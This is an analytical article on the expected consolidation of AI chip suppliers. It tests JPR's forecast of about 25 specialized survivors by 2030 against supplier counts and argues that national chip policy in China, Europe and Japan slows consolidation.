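JPR has been writing about consolidation for more than a year. In the release for the third quarter of 2025, Peddie said it would accelerate through the decade. The fourth-quarter edition described a market already "entering a new phase marked by consolidation", and in mid-2026, when the list had 153 suppliers, GraphicSpeak wrote, "That count will not hold." The fourth-quarter wording would have led a reader to expect fewer suppliers by now, but JPR lists more.

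The forecast that roughly 25 specialized companies will survive to 2030 dates back at least to the same third-quarter 2025 release. JPR doesn't define "specialized". For the forecast to hold, companies would have to leave the market at very different rates depending on whether the 25 are what remains of all suppliers or only of the start-ups.

| Starting group | Companies that must leave by the end of 2030 | Average per year, with no new entrants |
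|---|---|---|
| 154 suppliers in October 2026 | 129 | 30 |
| 99 start-ups in April 2026 | 74 | 16 |

The narrower reading is more likely, since nobody expects Intel or Google to disappear by 2030. Even on that reading, start-ups would have to leave at about twice the highest rate estimated for 2026. At the estimated rate of 8.6 a year, 58 of the 99 start-ups would remain.

Electronic Design made a forecast that can be checked sooner, predicting that the number of standalone suppliers would fall 40% within a year or two. Starting from 146 companies in January 2026, that would leave 88 by January 2028. JPR counted 154 in October, so its count would have to fall by 66 in 15 months. Electronic Design also predicted that the six start-ups that had each raised more than $1 billion would survive, while most of the others would look for buyers.

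JPR bases its longer forecast on the history of 3D graphics chips and of extended reality (XR), which covers virtual and augmented reality. Dozens of companies made graphics chips for PCs in the 1990s, and within about a decade Nvidia, AMD and Intel supplied nearly all of them. Some of the deals resembled Groq's. Around 2001, Nvidia bought the main assets of its rival 3dfx and hired many of its engineers, but did not buy the company.

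The analogy works best for data centers, where many start-ups want to run the same models for the same few customers. It is weaker for the whole industry. PC graphics chips did one job in similar machines, and shared software standards made them easy to swap. AI processors range from chips in toys to whole racks, and JPR itself says that one size "cannot" fit all needs. Its April release divides the market into five segments: autonomous systems, devices, connected objects, training and cloud inference. If each segment consolidated to five or six specialists, the total would be close to 25, but consolidation in cloud inference would not force it in sensors.

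Peddie's April remark that the market "has to peak this year" is hard to test because he gave no measure or threshold. JPR's figures for market value and number of suppliers have both risen since then. He could still be right about suppliers if their number falls through 2027.

### Suppliers that governments want to keep

National policy is the main force against consolidation. A government can subsidize a chip company, direct public buyers toward it, restrict foreign competitors or block a foreign takeover. The company can then survive on sales that would not support it in an open global market.

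Jon Peddie Research lists its examples under "AI sovereignty", but they depend on public support to very different degrees.

| Supplier | What JPR reports | What keeps it in the market |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head, China | Shipped the Zhenwu M890 and announced the V900 | Its parent, Alibaba, can use the chips in its own cloud |
| Huawei, China | Brought its Ascend chip plans forward again | A large parent company, and demand for local alternatives to Nvidia |
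| DeepSeek, China | Moved toward its own inference chip | Its own AI models need the computing |
| Xiaomi, China | Expanded its XRing chip program | Its own phones and other devices |
| SiPearl, France | Part of a European supply chain | European public funding for a home-grown processor |
| Axelera, Netherlands | Part of a European supply chain | Private investors, and possibly EU grants |
| Æther consortium, Europe | Part of a European supply chain | JPR gives no members or budget |
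| Fujitsu, Japan | Taking its Monaka processor to world markets | A large parent company and Japanese research funding |

Most of the Chinese companies in the table have a parent or a product that can use the chips. They could continue without a subsidy, although US export controls make their projects far more valuable. DeepSeek's project is still only a plan. Fujitsu's Monaka and SiPearl's Rhea are on the list partly because JPR defines AI processors broadly, as both are general-purpose Arm processors rather than dedicated AI chips.

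Denglin is a better example of how policy can support a small supplier. Blackwood reports that its business depends on customers who want affordable inference and chips that qualify for domestic procurement. Its shareholders reportedly include the state-linked China Internet Investment Fund. In October it passed its listing hearing in Hong Kong, where it plans to raise $300 million to $400 million. Denglin has less than 1% of its home market, which would make a GPU company elsewhere an obvious takeover candidate. But it made a small adjusted profit in early 2026, so domestic demand may be enough to keep it independent.

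China's larger chip companies have raised money by going public. Enflame was the last of the so-called four little dragons to list, after Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. Moore Threads alone raised $1.1 billion. The money reduces the pressure on them to merge for several years, although lower share prices since July have made it harder to raise more.

The European firm Axelera makes edge chips, as Hailo does. Hailo raised $344 million before it ran short of cash and sold for a fraction of its former value. Axelera has raised more than $450 million. *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Axelera is seeking EU grants as well as new investment, nine months after a $250 million round. Grants could help Axelera avoid a similar sale, but the talks may fail, and if Axelera does avoid one, the reason may be a stronger business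 rather than the grants. European ownership isn't guaranteed either, since Samsung co-led the latest round at Euclyd, which JPR also counts as part of Europe's own supply chain.

National support makes the forecast of 25 survivors harder to reach. Cambricon, Denglin, SiPearl, Axelera, Euclyd and the four dragons are all specialized companies with a stock market listing, a listing in progress, public support or recent large investors. If all nine survived, they would take more than a third of the 25 places before any American company was counted.

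Policy can also speed up consolidation within a country. A government with limited money may back one or two suppliers and let the others close, or press them to merge. The likely result is fewer suppliers in each region but more worldwide than JPR expects, so it makes sense to count arrivals and departures separately for China, Europe, Japan and the United States. A buyer should also count only the suppliers it is allowed to use. An American cloud company that can't buy from Huawei or Enflame can't use either to replace a supplier like Groq.
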